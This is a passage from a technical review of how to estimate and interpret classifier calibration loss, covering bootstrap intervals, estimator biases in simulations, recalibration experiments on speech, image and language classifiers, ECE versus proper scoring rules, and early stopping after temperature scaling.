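An estimate from one test set should come with an interval. The bootstrap draws n cases from the test set with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these estimates is a common 95% interval. Ferrer and Ramos recommend bootstrap intervals especially for small test sets.

If the recalibration map was fitted on separate data, resampling the per-case differences in loss before and after recalibration gives an interval for the gain from that map. In the running example, these differences have a standard deviation of 0.126 if the map is exact. The standard error is therefore 0.013 with 100 cases and 0.004 with 1,000, which gives 95% intervals of about ±0.025 and ±0.008. With 100 cases, the interval around an estimated calibration loss of 0.022 would include zero.

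Resampling the differences ignores the variation from fitting the recalibration map to different data. Including that variation requires resampling the cases and repeating the entire fit for each resample. With cross-validation, all copies of a case must go into the same fold, or the map will be tested on outcomes used to fit it.

Binned and isotonic estimates need more caution because resampling adds noise to already noisy data. In the running example with 100 cases, the binned estimate averages 0.025 and the bootstrap estimates average about 0.028, so the percentile interval is too high. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the interval will usually exclude the true value of zero, because the estimate is a sum of squares and almost never reaches zero. Simulating outcomes from the scores provides a better test of perfect calibration.

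### Assumptions and direction of error

| Estimator | What it assumes | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency at each distinct score | Many cases share each score | Up; equals the whole Brier score if all scores differ |
| Binning | Miscalibration is about the same throughout a bin | Up from noise, down when errors cancel within a bin |
| Binning with Ferro and Fricker's correction | As for binning, with at least two cases in each bin | Little bias from noise, down when errors cancel; can be negative |
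| Isotonic regression on the test set (CORP) | The true frequency never falls as the score rises | Up from fitting and testing on the same cases, down if the assumption fails |
| Drop in loss from a held-out or cross-validated map | Independent cases, and a map that can come close to C | Down on average; can be negative |
| Expected divergence from a fitted map | The fitted map equals C | Up if the map is noisy, often down if it is too rigid |
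| Kernel average over score vectors | Similar vectors have similar true frequencies | Up from noise, usually down from smoothing |
| Gruber and Bach's regression on pairs | The gap between S and C varies continuously | Either way, depending on the regression |

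## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

For a real classifier nobody knows C, so a positive estimate of calibration loss may come from the classifier or only from the estimator. A researcher can distinguish the two in a simulation by choosing the distributions that generate the cases, calculating the true probability of each class for each case, and using those probabilities as a classifier's scores. Their calibration loss is exactly zero, so a good estimate must be close to zero. The researcher can then distort the scores in a known way and check how much of the resulting increase in Brier score an estimate includes.

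### Scores spoiled on purpose

Ferrer and Ramos generate cases from several classes whose features follow normal distributions with different means and the same variance. The first class has 80% of the cases, and the others split the rest equally. Bayes' rule gives the true probabilities, which serve as the calibrated scores. Ferrer and Ramos then make three spoiled versions:

- Wrong prior: they apply Bayes' rule as if the last class had 90% of the cases. With two classes, this multiplies the odds of the second class by 36, so a true probability of 0.2 becomes a score of 0.9.
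- Overconfidence: they multiply the logarithm of each true probability by 5 and rescale the results to sum to 1. A true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.999.
- Both: they apply the wrong prior and then the scaling.

All three changes are one-to-one, so the four sets of scores have the same refinement loss, and their Brier scores and log losses differ only in calibration loss. The affine map on log scores can undo all three changes exactly by multiplying the logarithms by 1/5 and adding constants that correct the prior. Ferrer and Ramos acknowledge that this design favors the affine map.

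Their two-class test has only 400 cases so that overfitting will show. They fitted histogram binning and the affine map both on the whole test set and by cross-validation, and measured the drop in Brier score. For the calibrated scores, binning gave a positive calibration loss when fitted on the test set and a negative one when cross-validated. Both errors arose because the bin frequencies fit noise in the outcomes. The expected calibration error, which uses the same kind of bins on the same cases, was also above zero.

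The affine map has only two free parameters for two classes, so it was unlikely to overfit much. Both ways of fitting it gave estimates close to zero for the calibrated scores and clearly positive for the spoiled ones.

The ten-class test has 2,000 cases, about 1,600 in the first class and 44 in each of the others. The wrong prior multiplies the odds of the tenth class against the first by 2,916. Temperature scaling cannot add the constant needed to correct this, so its estimates of calibration loss were far too low for the wrong-prior scores. Ferrer and Ramos say that class frequencies in training and in use often differ, so this weakness also matters outside simulations. With the affine map and cross-validation, calibration loss was more than 70% of the log loss of the spoiled scores. The top-label version of ECE ranked the spoiled sets differently, partly because it ignores every probability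 except the highest.

### Treating the fitted map as the truth

When the output of a fitted map stands in for C, as in the expected-divergence estimate, the calibration and refinement terms add up to the total loss only if that total is also averaged over outcomes distributed according to the map's output. Ferrer and Ramos checked how far this total is from the actual average log loss of the two-class scores. The table gives the percentage error for test sets of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 cases, with cross-validated maps. A plus sign means the total was too high.

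| What stands in for C | Calibrated scores | Overconfident | Wrong prior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | +3, +5, +2 | +7, +10, +5 | −4, +2, 0 | −4, +2, 0 |
| Affine map | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Temperature scaling | −1, +1, 0 | −2, +1, 0 | −29, −28, −28 | −29, −28, −28 |
| Histogram binning | +2, +8, +9 | +171, +144, +132 | +15, +21, +17 | +62, +83, +82 |

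Even estimates based on the true probabilities differed from the actual loss by up to 10%, because the actual loss depends on which outcomes occurred. Histogram binning had much larger errors. For the overconfident scores, the total was up to 2.7 times the actual loss, and a hundred times more data barely reduced the error.

This happens because one bin can contain cases with very different true probabilities. After the scaling by 5, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a true probability of 0.39, and a score of 10⁻²⁰ to one of 0.0001. If a bin runs from 0 to 0.1, the recalibration map assigns both the same frequency, say 0.02. The log loss when an event happens at a score of 10⁻²⁰ is 46, so the average penalty computed from the map for that case is 0.02 × 46 = 0.92, while the true average is 0.005. The Brier score would limit such errors, because its penalty for a single case never exceeds 1.

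Temperature scaling again fails on the wrong prior, giving a total 28% to 29% too low. (The paper's text attributes this to the overconfident scores, but its numbers show no problem there, and a single temperature exactly undoes the scaling that made them overconfident.) The drop in loss avoids this error because it uses the actual average loss throughout.

### Why the log loss and the Brier score disagree

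Ferrer and Ramos also compared four classifiers on 100,000 two-class cases each, 60% of them from the first class. One classifier outputs the true probabilities. An underconfident one multiplies their logarithms by 0.48, and an overconfident one multiplies them by 2, which turns 0.9 into 0.988. The fourth is calibrated but works on harder data, in which the classes overlap more. The last three have the same log loss, measured relative to that of a constant base-rate forecast. Their Brier scores differ, and the overconfident classifier has a better score than the fourth.

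Suppose an overconfident classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to events that happen 95% of the time, and a calibrated one assigns 0.935 to events that happen 93.5% of the time. Both have a log loss of 0.24, but the overconfident classifier has the lower Brier score, 0.049 compared with 0.061. Calibration loss makes up 17% of the overconfident classifier's log loss but only 3% of its Brier score.

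The disagreement comes from the weight that each rule gives to different decisions. Take a user who acts when the score exceeds c, and set the cost of missing an event at 1/c and the cost of acting needlessly at 1/(1 − c). If the event happens, every user with c above the score s misses it, and the total cost over all these users is

∫ (1/c) dc, from s to 1, = −ln s

If it does not happen, every user with c below s acts needlessly, at a total cost of

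∫ 1/(1 − c) dc, from 0 to s, = −ln(1 − s)

These are the two penalties of the log loss. If we instead weight each user by 6c(1 − c), the totals become 3(1 − s)² and 3s², three times the Brier penalties. This weight is 1.5 at c = 0.5 and 0.06 at c = 0.99, so the Brier score gives little weight to bad decisions at extreme thresholds, where overconfident scores cause most of their harm.

Ferrer and Ramos conclude that the log loss, with its uniform weight, is a good default, and that the Brier score may be unsuitable where the stakes are high. But which score has the uniform weight depends on how the costs are scaled. Multiplying both of their costs by c(1 − c) gives 1 − c for a missed event and c for a needless action, the costs used earlier to derive the Brier score. With these costs, the Brier score has the uniform weight. Under Ferrer and Ramos's costs, a user with c = 0.99 loses 100 by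 acting needlessly, while a user with c = 0.5 loses 2. Anyone who prefers the log loss for its uniform weight therefore accepts that users with extreme thresholds have more to lose.

Every proper scoring rule for two outcomes is a weighted total of this kind, as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out, and its calibration loss therefore is too:

calibration loss = ∫ w(c) · [cost of deciding by S − cost of deciding by C] dc

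The earlier calculation for the Brier score is the case w = 2. A plot of the integrand against c would show a user with a known threshold whether the miscalibration matters for decisions at that threshold. In the running example, it matters only for c between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.7 and 0.9.

Since the weights differ, two rules can disagree about which classifier is worse calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) treats such disagreements as an obstacle to comparing calibration using proper scores. Ferrer and Ramos instead conclude that the developer should choose the rule whose weights fit the application, which requires some idea of the users' costs. Without that, reporting the calibration loss under both rules is safer.

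### Errors in the estimated curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues used simulations to compare isotonic regression with binning as estimators of C. They drew scores from three distributions: a uniform one, one whose density rises steadily between 0 and 1, and a mixture with most of its scores near zero, as when predicting a rare event. In some settings the scores could take any value, and in others only 10 or 50 distinct ones. Each outcome was drawn with its score as the probability, so every simulated classifier was calibrated. Binning used either 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or equally filled bins whose number grew with the test set size n, such as n^(1/3), which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases.

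Across 1,000 repetitions of each setting, isotonic regression had the lowest mean squared error in C at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the scores were unevenly spread and took many values, which is typical of machine learning classifiers. In further simulations based on data from meteorology, astrophysics, social science and economics, binning was slightly more accurate only when the true curve was nearly flat and there were very few bins. The 90% bands around the reliability diagram covered the true curve about 90% of the time or slightly more.

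These results concern the curve, not the calibration loss. The estimated loss is still biased upward when the same cases are used to fit the curve and compute the loss. The true curve was also the diagonal in the main simulations, so the assumption that C never falls as the score rises always held.

The bias in estimated ECE is a particular problem when comparing a classifier before and after recalibration. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner simulated models with perfect, mediocre and bad calibration and estimated the ECE of each on test sets of different sizes. The estimates rose as the test sets shrank, most steeply for the perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 100 cases with a true frequency of 0.5, the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by 0.04 on average. If the mean score is also 0.5, the whole 0.04 counts as miscalibration.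 If the mean score is 0.7, errors in the two directions cancel, and the average gap stays close to the true 0.2. Successful recalibration therefore increases the bias, so the difference between the two ECE values understates the improvement.

There is less evidence of this kind for problems with several classes. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) compared estimates of calibration error with the distance between a forecast and the distribution that generated the data. The estimates generally rose with that distance, except for the squared kernel calibration error, which tests whether the errors Y − S are related to the score and was noisier. An estimate that rises with the true value is good enough for ranking classifiers but may still be far from that value.

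### Real scores with simulated outcomes

A fully artificial simulation contains only the miscalibration that its designer thought to include. Ferrer and Ramos miscalibrated their scores by applying an affine transformation to the logarithms, and the affine recalibration map corrected it. This result does not show how often real classifiers are miscalibrated in this way.

Berta, Braun and colleagues therefore kept the scores of real classifiers and simulated only the outcomes. They took 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers from eight model families, such as random forests and neural networks. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, on held-out cases to predict the real outcomes from the scores. They applied the fitted model to the test scores, took its output as the true C, and drew new outcomes from those probabilities three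 times. The true calibration loss is then known, and the miscalibration resembles that of the real classifier to the extent that the fitted model captured it.

They ran 17 estimators on the binary problems. Most of those that fit their map to the evaluation cases overestimated the average absolute gap between S and C on 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. Estimators that use the cross-validated drop in loss overestimated it on 13% to 34%, because of noise in the test outcomes. Among the five multiclass estimators, the kernel average over score vectors, measured as a distance, was too high on 99% of the datasets. The cross-validated map that starts with temperature scaling and adds boosted trees was the most accurate of the five. It was also the most accurate for the squared gap in the binary problems, where only a simpler parametric map was statistically tied with it.

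The most accurate estimator missed most of the squared gap, which is the calibration loss under the Brier score. It recovered a median of 37% of the true value for two classes and 30% for more than two. For the absolute gap, the medians were 84% and 72%. The squared gap is harder to estimate because the map's squared error reduces the estimate by that amount, and when the calibration loss is small, the error can be nearly as large as the loss. The median absolute gap of the binary classifiers was 0.012. If every score were off by 0.012 and the map missed C by 0.01, the estimate would lose (0.01/0.012)², or 69%, of the true loss.

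The true losses are so small that the estimate is often negative, as it was for the squared gap in 189 of the 528 binary datasets. Replacing these negative values with zero always brought them closer to the true loss, and it reduced the summed absolute error from 36% of the summed true losses to 29%. This error is much smaller than the median shortfall, suggesting that the estimator does better on the classifiers with large calibration losses, which dominate the sum.

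An estimator with a strong upward bias can still be useful for comparing models. In binary problems, estimators of the absolute gap that fit and evaluate on the same cases ranked the eight models for each dataset more accurately than cross-validated estimators did. The upward bias is probably similar for models tested on the same cases, so it partly cancels in a ranking.

The team that built this benchmark also proposed the estimator that did best on it. To keep the comparison fair, the team generated the outcomes with a type of model that no estimator in the benchmark used. But the true curve is itself fitted, with noise that may make it rougher and harder to recover than the real classifier's curve. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, so the binary results mostly describe small calibration losses, where every estimator is least accurate. All 344 classifiers make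 predictions from tabular data, so the benchmark includes no image classifiers or language models.

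## Experiments that recalibrate trained classifiers

Researchers can estimate how badly calibrated a trained classifier is by fitting a recalibration map on some labeled cases, applying it to others, and measuring how much the loss falls.

### Fourteen speech, image and language systems

Ferrer and Ramos did this for 14 systems, using the affine map on log scores and cross-validating it on each test set. The test sets range from 1,821 film reviews to 721,788 pairs of voice recordings. They divide each log loss by the log loss from always predicting the base rates, so a value above 1 means that the scores are worse than having no classifier.

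The table shows 12 of the 14 systems, with figures from the August 2024 preprint of the paper, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The two omitted systems pick out one class of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. ECE is the binary version for the first four rows and the top-label version for the rest.

| Task | Classifier | Relative log loss, raw | Relative log loss, recalibrated | Share of loss removed | ECE, raw |
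|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic voice comparison | x-vector system | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| Speaker verification | x-vector system | 0.189 | 0.158 | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Film-review sentiment | GPT-2, four examples in the prompt | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 34.8% |
| Film-review sentiment | GPT-2, no examples | 0.917 | 0.495 | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| News topics (4) | GPT-2, no examples | 0.814 | 0.536 | 34.2% | 18.4% |
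| Emotion in speech (4) | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.635 | 0.615 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-20 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-19 | 0.153 | 0.103 | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | RepVGG | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ResNet-20 | 0.266 | 0.243 | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | VGG-19 | 0.392 | 0.247 | 36.9% | 19.7% |
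| CIFAR-100 photographs | RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 5.6% |

The voice-comparison system decides whether two recordings have the same speaker. Its raw scores had almost twice the log loss of the base-rate forecast, and at a threshold of 0.5 they produced nearly four times as many errors as always choosing the more common answer. After recalibration, the log loss fell almost to zero. With two classes, the recalibration map has only two parameters and keeps the order of the scores, so the system must already have ranked the pairs almost perfectly. Ferrer and Ramos remark that calibration seems to suffer more than discrimination when recordings differ from those used in training, which may be what happened here.

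GPT-2 with four example reviews in its prompt got 49.8% of the film reviews wrong, about the error rate of random guessing on a balanced set. Recalibration cut the error rate to 11.3%. The raw scores must nearly all have been on the same side of 0.5, with positive reviews generally scoring higher than negative ones. Temperature scaling could not have corrected this, because it never changes the predicted class.

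Language models can still need recalibration after fine-tuning. *Nuevo paper publicado en Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR)*, a notice from LIAA, an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, describes experiments with small amounts of labeled data. The models' probabilities for their answers were extremely poor. Fine-tuning greatly improved the decisions, but it overfitted and left the probabilities worse than they could have been. Adding recalibration to the fine-tuning improved both the decisions and the probabilities.

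Recalibration can help a user even when it doesn't change the error rate. VGG-19 misclassified about 26% of CIFAR-100 images both before and after recalibration. One of Ferrer and Ramos's tests set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining to answer, so always declining would give an average penalty of 0.1 per image. Using the raw scores to decide when to answer gave 0.158, because the network's overconfidence led to answers on many images where declining was better. Using the recalibrated scores gave 0.080.

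On CIFAR-10, RepVGG's raw scores had a lower loss (0.092) than ResNet-20's recalibrated scores (0.101), although recalibration would have removed a fifth of RepVGG's loss. RepVGG, which has about 27 million parameters to ResNet-20's 0.27 million, also did better under the three decision costs that Ferrer and Ramos tried, though the margin was tiny (0.309 against 0.311) when the classifier could decline to decide. They take this as proof that a miscalibrated classifier can be the better one to use.

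For the two-class tasks, they also fitted an isotonic map on the whole test set. This tends to overestimate calibration loss, while the cross-validated estimate tends to be too low, so the true value should lie roughly between the two. For GPT-2 with four examples, the two estimates nearly agree, with recalibrated losses of 0.385 and 0.404. For one of the single-class tasks from CIFAR-100, the cross-validated affine map removes 7% of the loss and the isotonic map removes 21%. That task has only about 100 positive cases among 10,000, so it is hard to tell which estimate is closer to the true value.

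These results are good evidence of what recalibration can repair, but they don't show how well calibrated current models are, because the models tested are old. VGG-19 dates from 2014, ResNet-20 from 2015, GPT-2 from 2019 and RepVGG from 2021. The maps were also fitted to cases from the same test set as the cases used to evaluate them, so a developer should expect less improvement if the labeled cases differ from those the classifier will be used on.

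### Maps that trade discrimination for calibration

The affine map barely changes the order of the scores. Maps that merge scores can lower the calibration loss and still make the classifier much worse, as *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows. It reexamines a 2022 study by Gupta and Ramdas that compared recalibration methods for image classifiers using a class-wise version of ECE. Histogram binning scored best when applied to each class separately, without the usual last step of rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The study did not report accuracy or any proper scoring rule.

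Resin took the same predictions from seven networks, fitted the maps on one set of images and measured the Brier score on another. He split the score into calibration loss and resolution with a separate isotonic regression for each class. The table averages the results over the seven networks on CIFAR-10. Every value except accuracy is the average over the ten classes, multiplied by 100, so the uncertainty is 9 (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). Dividing by 10 gives the Brier score summed over the classes.

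| Recalibration map | Brier score | Calibration loss | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning, not rescaled | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 1.237 | 0.070 | 7.833 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.770 | 0.047 | 8.277 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

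Histogram binning without rescaling cut the calibration loss by a factor of seven but more than doubled the Brier score. On CIFAR-100, the calibration loss fell from 0.039 to 0.003, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

A rough calculation suggests that bins with equal numbers of images would account for nearly all the damage, even if the maps had not overfitted. Suppose each class's map has 15 such bins. In CIFAR-100 only 1% of images belong to any one class, but the top bin holds 6.7% of all images. At most 15% of the images in that bin can belong to the class, so the map can never output more than about 0.15. An average image lands in the top bin of nearly seven classes, which all get about the same probability. Even a perfect classifier would be left with a resolution of 0.14 in the table's units, out of a possible 0.99, and Resin measured 0.128. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives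 7.33, and Resin measured 7.18.

Isotonic regression chooses its own blocks, so it can keep the few high scores apart from the many low ones, but it gives all scores within a block the same output. Resin smooths the fit by joining the medians of neighboring blocks with straight lines, which gives different scores different outputs. The smoothed and rescaled version had the lowest Brier score on both datasets and preserved resolution. The gain is small, about 2%, because calibration loss was only 8% of the Brier score to begin with. Some of the remaining 0.047 is probably upward bias, since Resin fits his isotonic estimate to the test labels.

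The split depends on which version of calibration it measures. Resin rescaled the estimated class frequencies to sum to 1, which brought the decomposition closer to the full version of calibration. This raised the calibration loss of unrescaled histogram binning on CIFAR-10 from 0.009 to 0.604, while the Brier score stayed at 1.832. The raw scores had a calibration loss of 0.059, so histogram binning removed most of the miscalibration by the first measure but increased it about tenfold by the second.

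A still simpler map can produce an almost perfect ECE. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) call it mean replacement in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. It keeps the classifier's predicted class, sets that class's probability to the accuracy on a held-out set, and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, so every case gets the same confidence. They tried it on a vision transformer, a type of image network, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs to fit the maps and 40,000 to test them. The table gives the Brier score in its summed form.

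| Recalibration map | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement is easily the best of the four maps by accuracy and ECE. But it discards all the information in the network's scores about which photographs were hard, and its losses depend only on the accuracy. When the predicted class is right, the log loss is −ln 0.8514 = 0.16. When it is wrong, the true class has a probability of 0.1486/999, and the log loss is 8.8. Weighting these by 0.8514 and 0.1486 gives 1.447, more than twice the log loss of the raw scores.

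Histogram binning and isotonic regression also gave lower accuracy and higher Brier scores here than no recalibration. The fitting set has 1,000 classes but only about ten photographs of each. Both maps can output a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log loss infinite if that class is the true one.

The drop in total loss equals the calibration loss that a recalibration map removes minus the refinement loss that it adds, so it is enough for comparing maps on one classifier.

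In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use this drop in Brier score to compare dozens of maps. They chose the Brier score over the log loss because a single infinite log loss would make an average infinite. They report nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a classifier with a dataset, though the counts they list add up to 1,791. In each experiment, they fit every map on validation cases and test it on new ones.

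Smooth maps beat binning across the benchmark. With many classes, maps designed for the whole score vector were essential. General-purpose learners such as gradient-boosted trees did poorly when applied to the scores without adaptation. This fits the earlier result that boosted trees estimate calibration loss well when temperature scaling is applied first and they only have to correct the remaining errors.

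Berta and colleagues rank maps by how often each beats the others, so a map can rank high even if its margins are very small. The ranking also comes mostly from tabular data, which 1,750 of the experiments use, while 41 use images and none use text.

### A gap that recalibration does not close

If recalibrating two classifiers doesn't remove the difference between their Brier scores, the difference should come from discrimination. Zhang, Liu and colleagues test such a case in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (October 2026). They train small classifiers, called readouts, on a language model's internal activations to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so that a system can decline to answer when the passage lacks it.

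Training a readout requires examples of unanswerable questions. These can include a passage that doesn't answer the question, which Zhang and colleagues call native training, or have the passage deleted, which they call empty training. Deleting the passage is simpler, but the readout may then learn little more than to detect missing text. In cross-validation, readouts from empty training separated answerable questions from questions without a passage almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.998 to 1. They separated answerable questions from questions with an unhelpful passage less well, with AUCs of 0.534 to 0.924.

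Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated both kinds of readout with Platt scaling, on the same labeled examples with their passages intact. They tested them on new questions from two datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, with two language models. Native training still gave the lower Brier score in all four comparisons. An isotonic regression fitted to the test labels splits the difference:

| Dataset and model | Brier score, empty | Brier score, native | Difference in calibration loss | Difference in resolution |
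|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| SQuAD, Gemma-2-9B | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0.017 |

Resolution accounts for more than three-quarters of each gap. (The parts do not always sum exactly because of rounding.) The AUCs on SQuAD were also higher after native training than after empty training, at 0.947 versus 0.923 for Qwen's readouts and 0.934 versus 0.904 for Gemma's. A map that keeps the scores in order cannot close such a gap, so a developer with the weaker readout would have to retrain it on better examples.

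The result holds for one way of building the readout. When Zhang and colleagues instead built it from the difference between the two classes' average activations and combined it with the language model's own output probabilities, empty training did slightly better for Gemma on SQuAD. A classifier can also do well on RepLiQA just by counting the words in the question and passage. The split of the Brier score is descriptive, and each test set has about 1,300 questions, so part of the calibration loss that remains for every readout, between 0.005 and 0.024, may be noise in the isotonic fit.

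### ECE and calibration loss compared

ECE averages the absolute gap between score and frequency, and the Brier score's calibration loss averages its square. Leaving aside errors from binning,

ECE² ≤ calibration loss ≤ ECE

The first inequality holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, and the second because no gap exceeds 1. Classifiers with the same ECE can have very different calibration losses. Suppose every score of one classifier is 0.14 too high, while another's scores are exactly right for four-fifths of its cases and 0.7 too high for the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.14, but the first has a calibration loss of 0.14² = 0.0196 and the second 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098, five times as much. The running example also has an ECE of 0.14, and its calibration loss is 0.022.

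The number that matters to a user depends on the user's threshold. Averaged over users with evenly spread cost ratios, miscalibration adds misclassification cost in proportion to the calibration loss, so it adds five times as much for the second classifier as for the first.

There is still an argument for the absolute gap. For a user with a single fixed threshold, the extra loss on one case never exceeds the gap, so the average extra loss never exceeds ECE, whatever the threshold. The average user is much better off with the first classifier, but both classifiers can reach this limit. If the miscalibrated cases all share one score, a user whose threshold lies just below it loses about 0.14 per case with either.

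ECE is hard to interpret because it has no natural scale. The voice-comparison system had an ECE of 8.6%, more than four times the base rate of the rarer answer, which was right for only about 2% of the pairs. Calibration loss is at least the square of the ECE, here 0.0074, which is more than a third of the Brier score of a constant forecast of the base rate (0.0196). The system's top-label ECE was only 1.8%. In speaker verification, where the rarer answer has a base rate of 1%, the raw scores had an ECE of only 0.2%, yet recalibration removed a sixth of their log loss.

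ECE can also be high when recalibration would remove little of the loss. RepVGG on CIFAR-100 had a top-label ECE of 5.6%, yet recalibration removed only 0.8% of its log loss. Ferrer and Ramos suggest that the other 99 probabilities were well calibrated, or that the affine map was too simple to correct the error. Consistent with the second explanation, the map lowered the ECE only to 5.0%. But the top-label error contributed little to the loss in either case. At an accuracy of about 78%, a gap of 5.6 points in the top probability adds roughly 0.009 to the log loss, which was about 0.92 in total.

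The lack of scale follows from a mathematical fact, that no proper scoring rule has the absolute distance as its divergence. Consider which single forecast q lies closest, on average, to the calibrated scores. For a proper scoring rule, the divergence is d(q, C) = L(q, C) − e(C). Since L is linear in its second argument, the average over all cases is

E[d(q, C)] = L(q, π) − E[e(C)]

The second term does not involve q, and propriety makes the first smallest at q = π, so the closest constant is always the base rate. In the running example, C is 0.7 for 40% of cases and 0.1 for the rest, so the base rate is 0.34. The average absolute distance from 0.34 is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.288, but from 0.1 it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Absolute distance favors the median over the mean, so it cannot be the divergence of any proper scoring rule. Ferrer and Ramos make the same argument with simulated scores.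 Because ECE uses absolute distance, it is not part of any total loss, and an ECE of 5% cannot be expressed as a share of one.

### Whether papers should report calibration

Ferrer and Ramos prefer calibration loss to ECE, but they argue that no calibration metric, including their own, should be used to judge a finished classifier. A proper scoring rule directly measures which of two classifiers gives better probabilities. Reporting ECE next to accuracy doesn't settle the choice when one classifier has lower ECE and the other has higher accuracy. Developers should measure calibration loss to decide whether to add a recalibration map, much as they compare training and validation curves to detect overfitting.

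They argue against the common view that a model must be calibrated to be used at all. Guo and colleagues wrote that a network should provide a calibrated confidence, and others have called calibration essential for safety. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, explains when that view is right. Someone who sees only a calibrated forecast, and who judges decisions by their expected value, can do no better than to treat the forecast as the true probability. The post concedes that this is nearly a tautology. It also no longer holds when the person knows more about the case, as a doctor who has examined the patient does.

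Ferrer and Ramos's best argument against requiring classifiers to be calibrated is that a constant forecast of the base rate meets the requirement perfectly. A rule that accepts this forecast but rejects RepVGG's raw scores on CIFAR-10 is hard to defend.

The best counterargument comes from their own results. VGG-19's raw scores on CIFAR-100 had a log loss 0.392 times that of the base-rate forecast, so by their criterion the classifier was clearly worth using. Yet a user who could decline to answer for a penalty of 0.1 did worse by trusting it than by declining every time. No user can be worse off trusting a perfectly calibrated classifier, because for each score the user picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, and the options include the action they would always take without the classifier. A low total loss does not guarantee this, because it averages over users, so gains for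 some can hide losses for others.

Ferrer and Ramos would say that the evaluator should then measure that user's costs directly, which they recommend whenever the decision is known. The disagreement is about what to do when the decision is unknown. If many people use a classifier and their thresholds are unknown, a small calibration loss gives each of them a little protection, while the total loss describes only their average.

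Chidambaram and Ge take a position between the two. They want papers to report calibration together with a total loss, both derived from the same proper scoring rule. They object that the influential paper by Guo and colleagues gives ECE in its main text and leaves the log loss to an appendix, and that some later papers, including early work on language models, report only accuracy and variants of ECE. Mean replacement would look excellent on those measures. They stress that their criticism does not overturn the papers' findings, many of which others have confirmed.

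Ferrer and Ramos can argue against this compromise that the total loss is enough. Only the total loss exposed the flaws in mean replacement and unrescaled histogram binning, and adding a calibration figure doesn't help a reader who must pick one classifier.

But the split matters to the many readers of a paper who can still change the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the raw scores of VGG-19 had a relative log loss of 0.153 and those of ResNet-20 had 0.122. After recalibration they had 0.103 and 0.101. Someone with a few hundred spare labeled images would want to know that recalibration could remove almost all of the difference. Someone using the weaker answerability readouts would want to know that recalibration had already done what it could and that only new training data would help. Ferrer and Ramos accept that developers can use calibration loss this way, so both sides ask for nearly the same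 thing when others will build on a classifier, namely the total loss before and after recalibration.

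## Experiments that choose a model by its loss after recalibration

Neural networks and boosted trees learn in steps, and a developer has to choose which step to keep. The usual rule, early stopping, keeps the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest loss on validation data. But that loss includes calibration loss, which the developer can remove afterwards by recalibrating. Suppose the validation loss is 0.42 after epoch 10, made up of a refinement loss of 0.40 and a calibration loss of 0.02. After epoch 30 it is 0.45, made up of 0.36 and 0.09. Early stopping keeps epoch 10, but perfect recalibration would reduce its loss only to 0.40, compared with 0.36 for epoch 30.

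Berta and colleagues describe how, in deep learning, the calibration loss and the loss left after recalibration typically reach their minima at different points in training. Once a network separates its training cases well, it lowers the training loss further by making its scores more extreme. It is less accurate on new cases, so these scores are overconfident there and the calibration loss rises. Meanwhile, the network may still be getting better at telling cases apart, which lowers the loss left after recalibration. Total validation loss is lowest somewhere between the two minima.

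### Stopping after a trial recalibration

The refinement loss equals the loss after the best recalibration map, so a developer can estimate it by recalibrating at every epoch. For neural networks, Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling:

1. Set aside validation cases.
2. After each epoch, compute the network's scores on them and find the single temperature that gives the lowest log loss.
3. Record the log loss with that temperature.
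4. When training ends, keep the epoch with the lowest recorded value.
5. Apply that epoch's temperature to the scores on new cases.

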